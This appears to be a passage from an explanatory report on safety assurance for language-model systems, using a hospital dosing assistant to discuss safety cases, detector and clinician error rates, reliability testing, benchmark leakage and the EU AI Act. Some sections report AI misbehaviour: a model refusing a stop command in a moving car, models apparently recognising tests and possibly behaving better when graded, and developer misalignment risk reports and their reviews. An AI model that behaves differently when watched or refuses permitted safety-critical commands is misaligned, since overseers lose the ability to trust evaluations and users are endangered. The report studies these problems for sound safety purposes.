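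They then tested four models, the newest being GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, on 30 spoken commands for motorways, junctions and car parks. Some answers arrived in less than a tenth of a second, but some of the models that do best on other tasks took many seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second. One model refused an instruction to stop, which could cause a crash in a moving car.

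The experiment was too small to show how often these failures would happen on the road, and the researchers offer it only as proof that they can happen. Newer models may also be faster. The written argument is still useful because it shows what is missing. A standard existed for each cause of delay, but nobody could explain how a safety monitor would recognise that the model had misunderstood the driver. Feakins and colleagues therefore left that part incomplete, and a manufacturer would have to complete it before claiming that the car was safe.

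### How many patients would the dosing assistant injure?

The table of evidence for the dosing assistant contains enough numbers to estimate the harm. The assistant gives 20 wrong answers a day. The detector flags 16, which a pharmacist corrects, and 4 get past it. If clinicians miss one in four of those, and one in 100 of the missed errors injures a patient, then:

injuries a year = 4 × 1/4 × 1/100 × 365 = 3.65

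That is about four injuries a year, within the hospital's limit of five. But the calculation assumes that clinicians are as good at catching the errors that fool the detector as they are at catching any others. Suppose the same errors tend to fool both, and clinicians miss three in four of the ones that get past the detector:

injuries a year = 4 × 3/4 × 1/100 × 365 = 10.95

With about 11 injuries a year, the assistant would be slightly more dangerous than the printed tables that it replaced.

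Testing the detector and the clinicians separately can't show which estimate is right. This table divides the 20 wrong answers according to what the detector does with each one and whether clinicians would catch it without the detector's help:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it, clinicians would catch it | 12 | 14 |
| Detector flags it, clinicians would miss it | 4 | 2 |
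| Detector passes it, clinicians catch it | 3 | 1 |
| Detector passes it, clinicians miss it | 1 | 3 |
| Injuries a year | about 4 | about 11 |

In both columns, the detector flags 16 of the 20 errors and clinicians catch 15. A safety case that cited only those two success rates would look the same in either situation. The figure it needs is how often clinicians miss an error that the detector has already missed:

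P(both miss) = P(detector misses) × P(clinicians miss, given that the detector missed)

The detector and the doctor are likely to miss some of the same mistakes. If the model gives the same withdrawn dose every time, a detector that looks for disagreement among the model's answers will not flag it, and a doctor who trained when that dose was standard may miss it too. Staff may also check an answer less carefully because the detector has not flagged it.

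The hospital can measure the missing figure by planting errors that the detector has already let through and counting how many the clinicians catch. Until then, it can assume the worst case, in which clinicians miss all four, and base its argument on about 15 injuries a year. That estimate does not depend on whether the mistakes are independent. It exceeds the limit, so the hospital would have to add another safeguard or restrict what the assistant does.

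The figure of one injury per 100 missed errors has the same weakness. Clinicians probably notice a tenfold overdose more often than a dose that is 10% too high, so the errors they miss may be less dangerous than average. But a missing warning about kidney failure is hard to notice and potentially serious. Since few studies of hospital AI track whether missed errors lead to injuries, this figure is probably the least certain in the calculation.

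### Why one evaluation won't do for every use

A hospital can't take these numbers from a general benchmark. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) states that general performance benchmarks have no value as evidence in most safety-critical contexts, because the seriousness of an error depends on where it occurs.

Their example comes from preparing patients for surgery. Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs indefinitely sensitive to the high levels of oxygen that anaesthetists routinely give. In these patients, that oxygen can cause severe and often fatal lung damage. Hospitals once put a warning sticker on the front of the paper notes. If a language model summarises the record and leaves out the word "bleomycin", a benchmark would count one omission, just as it would for a missing mention of an old sprained ankle.

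Clegg and colleagues report that the only way so far to check for omissions is to compare the output with the source by hand. They suggest that the developer argue in the safety case either that an omission is unlikely in the task or that it would not contribute to any known hazard. The second argument fails for a summary of a surgical patient's record. Instead of asking for a summary, the hospital could have the model answer a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has ever had bleomycin. The model could still answer wrongly, but the hospital could count how often it did.

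To check the system while it is in use, they propose combining several weighted measures and sending an answer to a person when the judge models disagree. As with the detector and the clinicians, this won't catch mistakes that all the judges share.

General benchmarks are probably still useful as evidence, since they can rule out a poor model, but arguing that a model is safe takes more evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way to test finished applications for unsafe output, raises a different concern. If each application's developer has to do the testing, the companies that build the underlying models may do less of it, although they are in the best position to fix the problems it finds.

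### Assuring the model or guarding against it

Researchers at the University of York developed *AMLAS* (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning model. Developers turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model and collect evidence at each stage, from choosing the data to monitoring the model in use. The method works well when one organisation controls every stage, as a hospital would if it trained a small classifier on its own records to flag doubtful answers.

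AMLAS is much harder to apply to a commercial language model because, as Feakins and colleagues explain, the organisation that uses the model doesn't control its training data or how the developer trained it. They distinguish *upstream* assurance, which concerns the general-purpose model, from *downstream* assurance, which concerns a particular use. A hospital, for example, is responsible for downstream assurance but depends on upstream evidence that it can't collect.

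Habli and colleagues designed the BIG argument to connect the two. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the overall argument has four parts:

- An ethical argument covers who benefits from the system and who bears the risk.
- A system argument covers hazards, safeguards and the people who use the system.
- An argument for models with a specific purpose follows AMLAS.
- An argument for general-purpose models uses evaluations, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave.

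The ethical part can expose problems that don't show in the total number of injuries. If the dosing assistant injured four patients a year, the total would be within the hospital's limit, but all four might be among the few patients who need an interpreter. Under the BIG argument, the hospital would have to justify that distribution as well as the total. The system part would contain most of the hazard analysis, and the specific-purpose part could cover retrieval from the drug list.

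The part about general-purpose models is the least developed, and Habli and colleagues call its existing templates preliminary. The BIG argument shows where evidence about the model belongs and what it has to support, but a hospital still has a gap in its safety case if its vendor provides no such evidence.

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby respond to that gap differently, with what they call the *dependability* perspective. In conventional safety engineering, people must understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely before they trust it. Since nobody can do this for a large language model, they would rely on the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can verify. Telling the model never to recommend an overdose would not count, because that still relies on the model to follow the instruction, a criticism that Feakins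 and colleagues also repeat.

Aircraft engineers have used this kind of design for years. Habli and colleagues describe a drone in which an AI program stabilises the flight while a simple monitor blocks sudden, large changes to the propellers. If the program performs badly, the drone can switch to a conventional controller. The safety argument then depends mostly on the monitor, and the requirements for the AI program can be less strict.

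For the dosing assistant, the equivalent is ordinary software that blocks any dose above the maximum in the drug list. Suppose the detector and clinicians miss some of the same errors, so that three wrong answers a day get past both. If the dose limit stopped two of the three, the estimate would fall from 11 injuries a year to about 4. But a safeguard that catches many errors on its own may add little to those already in place. Clinicians may already catch most doses that are far too high, in which case the three remaining errors would be within the limit and the software would stop none of them.

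Simple guards also work only where simple rules exist. Software can compare a dose with a maximum, but it can't easily tell whether a summary has left out something important. Habli and colleagues describe a similar problem with programs that identify objects in images, which usually have no correct answer to compare their output with while they are running. If a guard needs another AI model to understand the situation, there is again the problem of whether that model can be trusted.

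A hospital that buys its model has good reason to start with guards, because it controls the software around the model and can test that software thoroughly. Relying on guards favours narrow uses, such as looking up a dose, over open-ended ones, such as summarising a patient's history. For open-ended uses, the hospital has to rely more on evidence about the model itself.

### Safety arguments from model developers

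Some developers of the most capable models now publish their own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three sources of catastrophic harm: misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend; the automation of AI research; and chemical and biological weapons. These upstream arguments don't concern any particular product, so a hospital could not use them to show that the model gives correct doses.

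The misalignment section is structured much like a conventional safety case. It contains eight numbered claims, several of which rest on smaller ones. Claim 7, that the threat analysis is sufficient, serves as a confidence argument about the list of hazards. A section on limitations describes possible defeaters, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Each smaller claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker evidence into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the smaller claims could not all be wrong for the same reason. But if models behave better when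 they recognise a test, both the current test results and the experience with earlier models could be misleading. The same problem arises with the detector and the clinicians.

In October 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers assessed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that this conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

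A safety argument that depends on limited capability gets weaker with each new model, even if the safeguards stay the same. Similarly, a hospital may consider its assistant safe because it can only display text. If the hospital later lets the assistant send prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, it will need a new safety argument, even if the model's error rate has not changed.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's reasoning but ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions at its request. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker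 than the public evidence suggested.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The reviewers had extensive access to private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

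In both autumn reviews, METR agreed that the current risk was low but doubted part of Anthropic's assessment. These doubts matter even if the conclusion is right, because a developer will need the same methods to notice when the risk is no longer low.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues that auditing such claims is premature. Cotra writes that companies do not yet make structured, standardised statements about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address this criticism, since a reviewer can challenge them one at a time. But two experts could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether it makes something "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The hospital's limit of five injuries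 a year is easier to check, because someone can count the injuries.

### Can language models write or review safety arguments?

Safety cases take a lot of work. One for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to draft arguments and look for defeaters.

Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on the subject by May 2025 and concluded that none had demonstrated that language models do this effectively. Eight described some kind of test. Four asked models questions such as how many elements a goal structure contains, but the answers are in manuals freely available online. Correct answers about notation also don't show that a model can recognise an unsafe design.

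Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In the most relevant one, researchers gave a model 58 statements from a safety argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and asked it to find defeaters. The model fully identified more than half of the defeaters on the researchers' list.

Graydon and Lehman raise two objections to tests like this. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have been repeating text from its training data. They were also small academic examples, without most of the detail that aircraft certification requires. Comparing the model's output with a human list also gives no credit for a valid defeater that people overlooked, which would be the most valuable kind. The result is encouraging, but it could overstate or understate how much a model would help with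 a real safety case.

Some studies scored the models' arguments by how closely the wording matched a human version. Clegg and colleagues object that such scores don't measure meaning or detect missing information. "The dose must exceed 5 mg" and "the dose must not exceed 5 mg" differ by one word but give opposite instructions, and following the wrong one could kill a patient.

Models have improved a great deal since May 2025, so their failures in those studies are weak evidence about current models. Graydon and Lehman show a Google search for safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, in which the AI summary discussed masks and gloves. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the tests would still be flawed. A fairer test would use a full-sized, unpublished safety case with known faults, and compare engineers using a language model with engineers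 using only a checklist. Graydon and Lehman suggest a checklist as an alternative to a model because, if models are useful mainly for recalling common defeaters, a list of those defeaters might work just as well.

Safety arguments may also be harder to review than code analyses. In the study by Li, Ma and colleagues, a panel of language models missed most of the wrong code analyses even though it had a reference answer. A safety argument usually has no reference answer, so a reviewer has to work out independently what a sound argument would look like.

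Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the hard part of a safety case, and that automation can't remove the need for it but can tempt people to skip it. Supervising a model's draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody has measured how well engineers do it. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) distinguishes struggle that helps people produce a good case from struggle that gets in their way. A language model that collects 400 documents and checks their dates would reduce the unhelpful struggle. A model that writes the argument for why a dose limit is safe could remove the useful struggle, and with it the hospital's best chance of noticing that the limit is wrong for patients with kidney failure.

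A team could keep that benefit by writing its own argument and list of defeaters first, then asking a model for more. Its engineers would have to read and reject some bad suggestions, but a single good one could prevent an accident. They might, however, wrongly treat a short list from the model as proof that nothing was missing. Engineers now have to justify using AI in this work, but Bloomfield expects the burden of proof to shift eventually, so that they may have to justify not using it.

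## How much testing would show that a model is safe enough?

The estimate of about four injuries a year for the dosing assistant came from multiplying several rates, so an error in any of them would change it. The hospital could instead let staff use the assistant and count the injuries. Four injuries a year is roughly one for every 100,000 questions, so the hospital would have to keep counting for a long time to learn much.

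### The rule of three

Suppose each answer has the same small probability p of harming a patient, independently of the others. The chance that n answers in a row do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even after a harm-free run, p could be above zero, but it is unlikely to be so high that such a run had less than a 5% chance of happening. The value of p at which the chance is exactly 5% is the 95% upper bound:

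(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*.

To show that the assistant causes fewer than 1 injury in 100,000 questions, the hospital needs about 300,000 questions without an injury. At 1,000 questions a day, that takes 300 days, by which time the vendor may have replaced the model. A single injury during the test raises the requirement to about 474,000 questions. Even an assistant with a true injury rate of 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 questions without an injury.

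A perfect record in a smaller test shows much less. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that uses language models to turn plain descriptions into formal engineering models. The software succeeded in all 604 test cases, but the paper concludes only that the failure rate is below about 0.5% for the mixture of prompts and models tested.

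### A billion hours without a failure

Civil aircraft have a much stricter target, which is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why testing alone can't demonstrate this. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, then:

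P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore only 50%. A 50% chance of running for another billion hours without a failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

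Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold between its 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A vendor's long list of corrected errors is therefore weak evidence that the remaining error rate is low.

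Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. The dosing assistant partly fits, since a vendor could run many copies and get 300,000 answers overnight. But someone has to judge the answers, and at a minute each, that would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. A model could judge them faster, but its mistakes would far outnumber errors as rare as 1 in 100,000. Such a test also counts wrong answers instead of injuries, because no patient receives the doses.

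In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still considered the basic message of their earlier paper valid. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but more of the remaining doubt was then about how the tests were set up and how the results were judged.

### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how far this knowledge can shorten a test. Suppose the failure rate must be below a limit b, the developers aimed for a much lower rate g, and an assessor has prior confidence θ that they achieved it. After n trials without a failure:

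confidence that the rate is below b ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−n(b − g)))

The formula is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and that a system that misses the goal has a rate just above the limit, where testing is least likely to detect the miss.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars meant to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The table shows how many fatality-free miles would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The last column uses the same formula for the dosing assistant, with a limit of 1 injury in 100,000 questions and a goal 100 times lower.

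| Prior confidence that the goal was met | Miles without a fatality | Questions without an injury (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior evidence used | 275 million | 300,000 (300 days) |
| 90% | 69 million | 75,000 (75 days) |
| 10% | 476 million | 520,000 (520 days) |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to a quarter of its length, but the hospital has to justify the 90%. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify. The hospital's equivalent is the software that blocks doses above the maximum in the drug list. A vendor's track record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if eight earlier products all met the requirement, the expected chance that a ninth will meet it is 90%, assuming it is similar to the others.

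In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate that conventional assurance gives about a tenfold increase in the failure-free operation that testing can predict. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system has no dangerous faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that AI systems can get this benefit, because the engineers' prior confidence comes from understanding how a system works.

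### Test questions unlike the real ones

The calculations so far treat the test questions as a random sample of the questions staff will ask. Reliability engineers call the mix of real inputs the *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on this mix. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the easier test, it would get about 87% right, but with the proportions reversed it would get about 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results changed little with the mix.

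Weighting the results to match normal use helps, but it can't make up for kinds of question that the test left out.

### Leaked test questions

A model that saw the test questions in training may be recalling the answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested this on four public base models by letting them continue writing after they had answered a benchmark question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, the model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last. Two of the other models lost less than two points.

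This adjustment is harsh, since the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. It is also incomplete, because it misses questions that a model remembers but doesn't reproduce exactly. Another way to look for memorization is to change the tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of 89 familiar programming tasks but only 68.0% after small changes to their requirements or starting code, though the changes may have made some tasks harder.

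Developers have had to abandon tests for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rates on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and re-examined that test too.

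Keeping test questions private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) finds that this addresses only one of at least five kinds of contamination. Hospital staff could cause another kind by repeatedly adjusting the assistant's instructions until it passes the same 500 private questions. The final score would then be too high, even though nobody leaked anything.

### Answers that vary and failures that cluster

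Because a model's answers vary between attempts, one that gets a question wrong 2% of the time has a 94% chance of answering it correctly three times in a row. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that for about 7.5% of prompts, a single test of a small Llama model gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 attempts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that a small Gemma model's estimated failure rate was near zero after a few attempts per prompt and rose with more attempts. Larger models may be more consistent, but a few attempts per prompt can miss rare failures in any model.

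Accuracy also depends on how a prompt is written. Zhao cites a 2024 study in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted one old model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A random sample of nurses' real messages already includes this variation, unlike a list of 1,000 neatly worded questions. Asking each question on that list 300 times would produce 300,000 answers but show little about how well the model would answer a new one.

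The rule of three also requires failures to be independent, but some faults affect many answers at once. For example, a faulty update to the drug list could make the assistant unreliable for a whole day. In the extreme case, where each day's answers are either all reliable or all unreliable, 300 harm-free days count as 300 trials, not 300,000, and show only that fewer than 1 day in 100 is bad.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) analysed how uncertainty about whether failures cluster affects an assessor's conclusions. Assuming that test outcomes are independent was sometimes harmless, but in other cases it made the conclusion too optimistic. In some scenarios, a test run with no failures gave less confidence than one with a few. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a run with no failures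 may only mean that the first cluster has not yet occurred.

### Models that recognise a test

Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. If a language model also behaved better in tests than in use, more test questions would only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, rather than in use.

Models sometimes show signs of detecting that they are being graded. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2's written reasoning on one programming task included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior", although the model could not see any tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that in 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent grading rules that were not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Neither result shows that the models would have behaved worse without a test. But Anthropic lists models'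 recognition of tests among the limitations of its safety argument, and outsiders cannot reliably rule out that a model recognized a test.

A hospital can look for the effect by asking the model the same questions in two forms, one laid out like an examination and the other copied from nurses' messages. If the error rates differ for any reason, the examination results are a poor guide to how the model will perform on the wards.

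### Scores and models that change without notice

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Later that afternoon it listed 2%, and by the next evening it listed 4.2% again. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes for Fortune through archived copies of the page. The listed rate for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

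OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is plausible, but readers can't check it. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about four answers out of 200, which could easily be chance, but 110 out of 5,000, which would need another explanation.

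Test conditions can matter far more than this. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said the higher figure came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy.

None of this shows that developers routinely inflate their scores, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared eight developers' published scores on a science test with its own results and found no significant differences. However, it checked only one model per developer on one test, and it probably could not have detected gaps smaller than about five points.

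A published score would be more useful with a record of the model version, settings, tools, number of questions and grading method, and a dated note of any change to them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has dated notes about changes to how it runs the test. Hospitals need the same information about the product they use, because a vendor can change the model, its hidden instructions or its search software without changing the product's name. A hospital can ask the assistant the same 200 questions every night to help detect unannounced changes.

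### Asking less of the model

The length of the test depends on how much the hospital relies on the model. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidance that let nobody assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. If the dose limit stopped nine in ten of the answers that would otherwise injure someone, the assistant could give as many as 1 such answer in 10,000. The hospital could show that the assistant met this rate with 30,000 questions answered without harm, or 30 days of use. The dose limit would have to stop nine in ten of the errors that the other safeguards miss.

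Restricting the subject also makes a thorough test possible. An assistant that covers 200 drugs at five levels of kidney function has 1,000 combinations, and a pharmacist could check one answer for each in about 17 hours, at a minute each. This would test every drug at every level of kidney function, but not every way of wording the question.

### Silent trials and staged release

In a *silent trial*, the assistant answers nurses' real questions, but nobody on the ward sees the answers. If pharmacists check 100 random answers a day for 30 days and find that 2% are wrong, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. Because the questions are real and recent, few should be unrepresentative or leaked, and they contain few signs of a test. But a silent trial can't show how often staff would catch the errors, or what they would ask once they could see the answers.

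A *staged release* starts with few users and expands as evidence builds up. In Bloomfield and Rushby's aircraft example, a new type needs to avoid catastrophic failures for about a billion hours over its lifetime. Only a few aircraft fly in the first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours may be enough at that stage. With Bloomfield and Rushby's tenfold credit for prior assurance, that takes 10,000 hours of testing, and each safe year then supports a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for self-driving cars.

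Without that credit, expansion has to be slow. After 9,000 harm-free questions on one ward, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance that the next 1,000 will also be harmless, but only a 50% chance that the next 9,000 will be. The first patients therefore face more uncertainty than later ones. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some systems may start under less strict requirements, but regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle.

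### Monitoring and the expiry of evidence

After release, counting wrong answers gives an earlier warning than counting injuries. Suppose a pharmacist checks 50 random answers a day. At an error rate of 2%, the pharmacist should find about 10 errors in ten days, or about 20 if the rate doubled. An alarm set at 17 errors would go off by mistake about once a year and would catch a doubling within ten days about four times in five. By contrast, if injuries rose from 4 a year to 11, most months would still have no more than one.

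Zhao proposes a dated record for each reliability claim, which names the users, the version, what counts as a failure, the limit and the changes that require a new assessment. In an invented example about customer support, the limit is a 2.5% failure rate. The best estimate is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. Nobody has tested Zhao's full method in practice, but a hospital could adopt the record straight away. For the dosing assistant, its expiry rules might be:

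| Change | Evidence that expires | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Error rate, and the catch rates of the detector and staff | Silent trial, then staged release |
| The hospital updates its drug list | Results for the affected drugs | Tests of those drugs |
| Another ward starts using the assistant | The match between tested and real questions | A sample of that ward's questions |
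| The hospital changes the judge model | Comparisons with earlier scores | Grading of a stored set of answers |
| Six months pass without a known change | The assumption that use has stayed the same | A new random sample |

Some evidence may carry over from an old model to a new one, but less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a fatality before its software was updated. The new version needed no more miles if an assessor was certain that it was no worse than the old one. It needed another 19 million if the assessor was 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80% confidence. The last figure is more than the original version had needed, because the original had strong prior evidence of its own, while the new version relied on a comparison that had a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

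After its original 75-day test, the dosing assistant would need about 21 more harm-free days at 99% confidence, or about 190 at 80%, by the same method. A vendor's announcement that its new model is better would hardly justify 99% confidence. If the vendor replaced the model every six months, the hospital might never finish testing one version before the next arrived, so it would need the right to keep using an old version for longer.

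## What do laws and technical standards require?

The main laws and standards give no figure for how often a tool such as a hospital's dosing assistant may be wrong. Most leave the maker to choose a level of accuracy and justify it. The most detailed law is the European Union's AI Act, but its main duties for medical software do not apply until 2028. Medical device law already applies, though some LLM tools fall outside it. The technical standards are voluntary, and Europe's detailed rules for AI in aviation are still proposals.

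### When the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
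| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as emergency triage and legal research for judges |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The dosing assistant would normally fall in the last row. EU medical device law requires an independent assessment of most software that informs treatment decisions. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a product that needs such an assessment or a safety component of one. A research tool for lawyers, unlike one for judges, is generally not high-risk. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European army's equivalent of Maven would be exempt.

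The 2026 changes narrowed the definition of "safety component". A feature that only assists users or adds convenience does not have a safety function. But a component still counts if its failure would endanger people. The maker of an infusion pump with a built-in chat assistant therefore could not avoid the duties just by calling the assistant a convenience.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give more detail but are not binding. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a system can still be high-risk under the draft even if a person checks its output. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that a vendor can't avoid the category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

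Products already on sale are exempt from the new duties as long as their design doesn't change significantly. If a vendor launches a dosing assistant in July 2028, it can keep selling that version to private hospitals under this exemption. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change, which gives the vendor a reason to keep an old model that makes more mistakes.

The duties themselves may also shrink. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, so that makers can skip the overlapping parts of the AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the 2026 changes mostly provided more time.

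### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The Commission's summary of the article leaves out that qualification. Developers must also record where the data came from and look for biases that could affect people's health.

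The article does not mention documents that a system retrieves while in use. A hospital's drug list probably counts instead as *input data*. The Act requires the organisation using the system to keep input data relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data. Neither provision explicitly requires anyone to remove a withdrawn dosing table, although a maker that ignored the problem would struggle to meet the Act's separate duty to manage risks.

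Checking whether a system makes errors more often for some groups than for others can require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The 2026 changes let organisations that use high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. Previously, only the makers of these systems could do this. The hospital must first establish that anonymised or artificial data would not be enough, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

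*Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply clear instructions, including the system's known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. The article does not require the maker to explain how the model computed a given dose.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who check a system's output be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. But in the trials with planted errors, even doctors trained to evaluate AI output often followed bad advice. A vendor could warn nurses about automation bias without measuring how many errors the nurses catch.

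The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, consistent performance throughout the system's life, and protection against attacks such as data poisoning. The maker must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions, but the article does not set a minimum accuracy or specify a metric. A buyer comparing two products would need to know which metric each vendor used, because the choice of denominator alone can make the same results look several times better or worse.

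*Harmonised standards* are meant to fill in such details. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a maker who follows one meets the matching legal duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The bodies published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Makers therefore do not yet have a harmonised method for measuring accuracy under Article 15.

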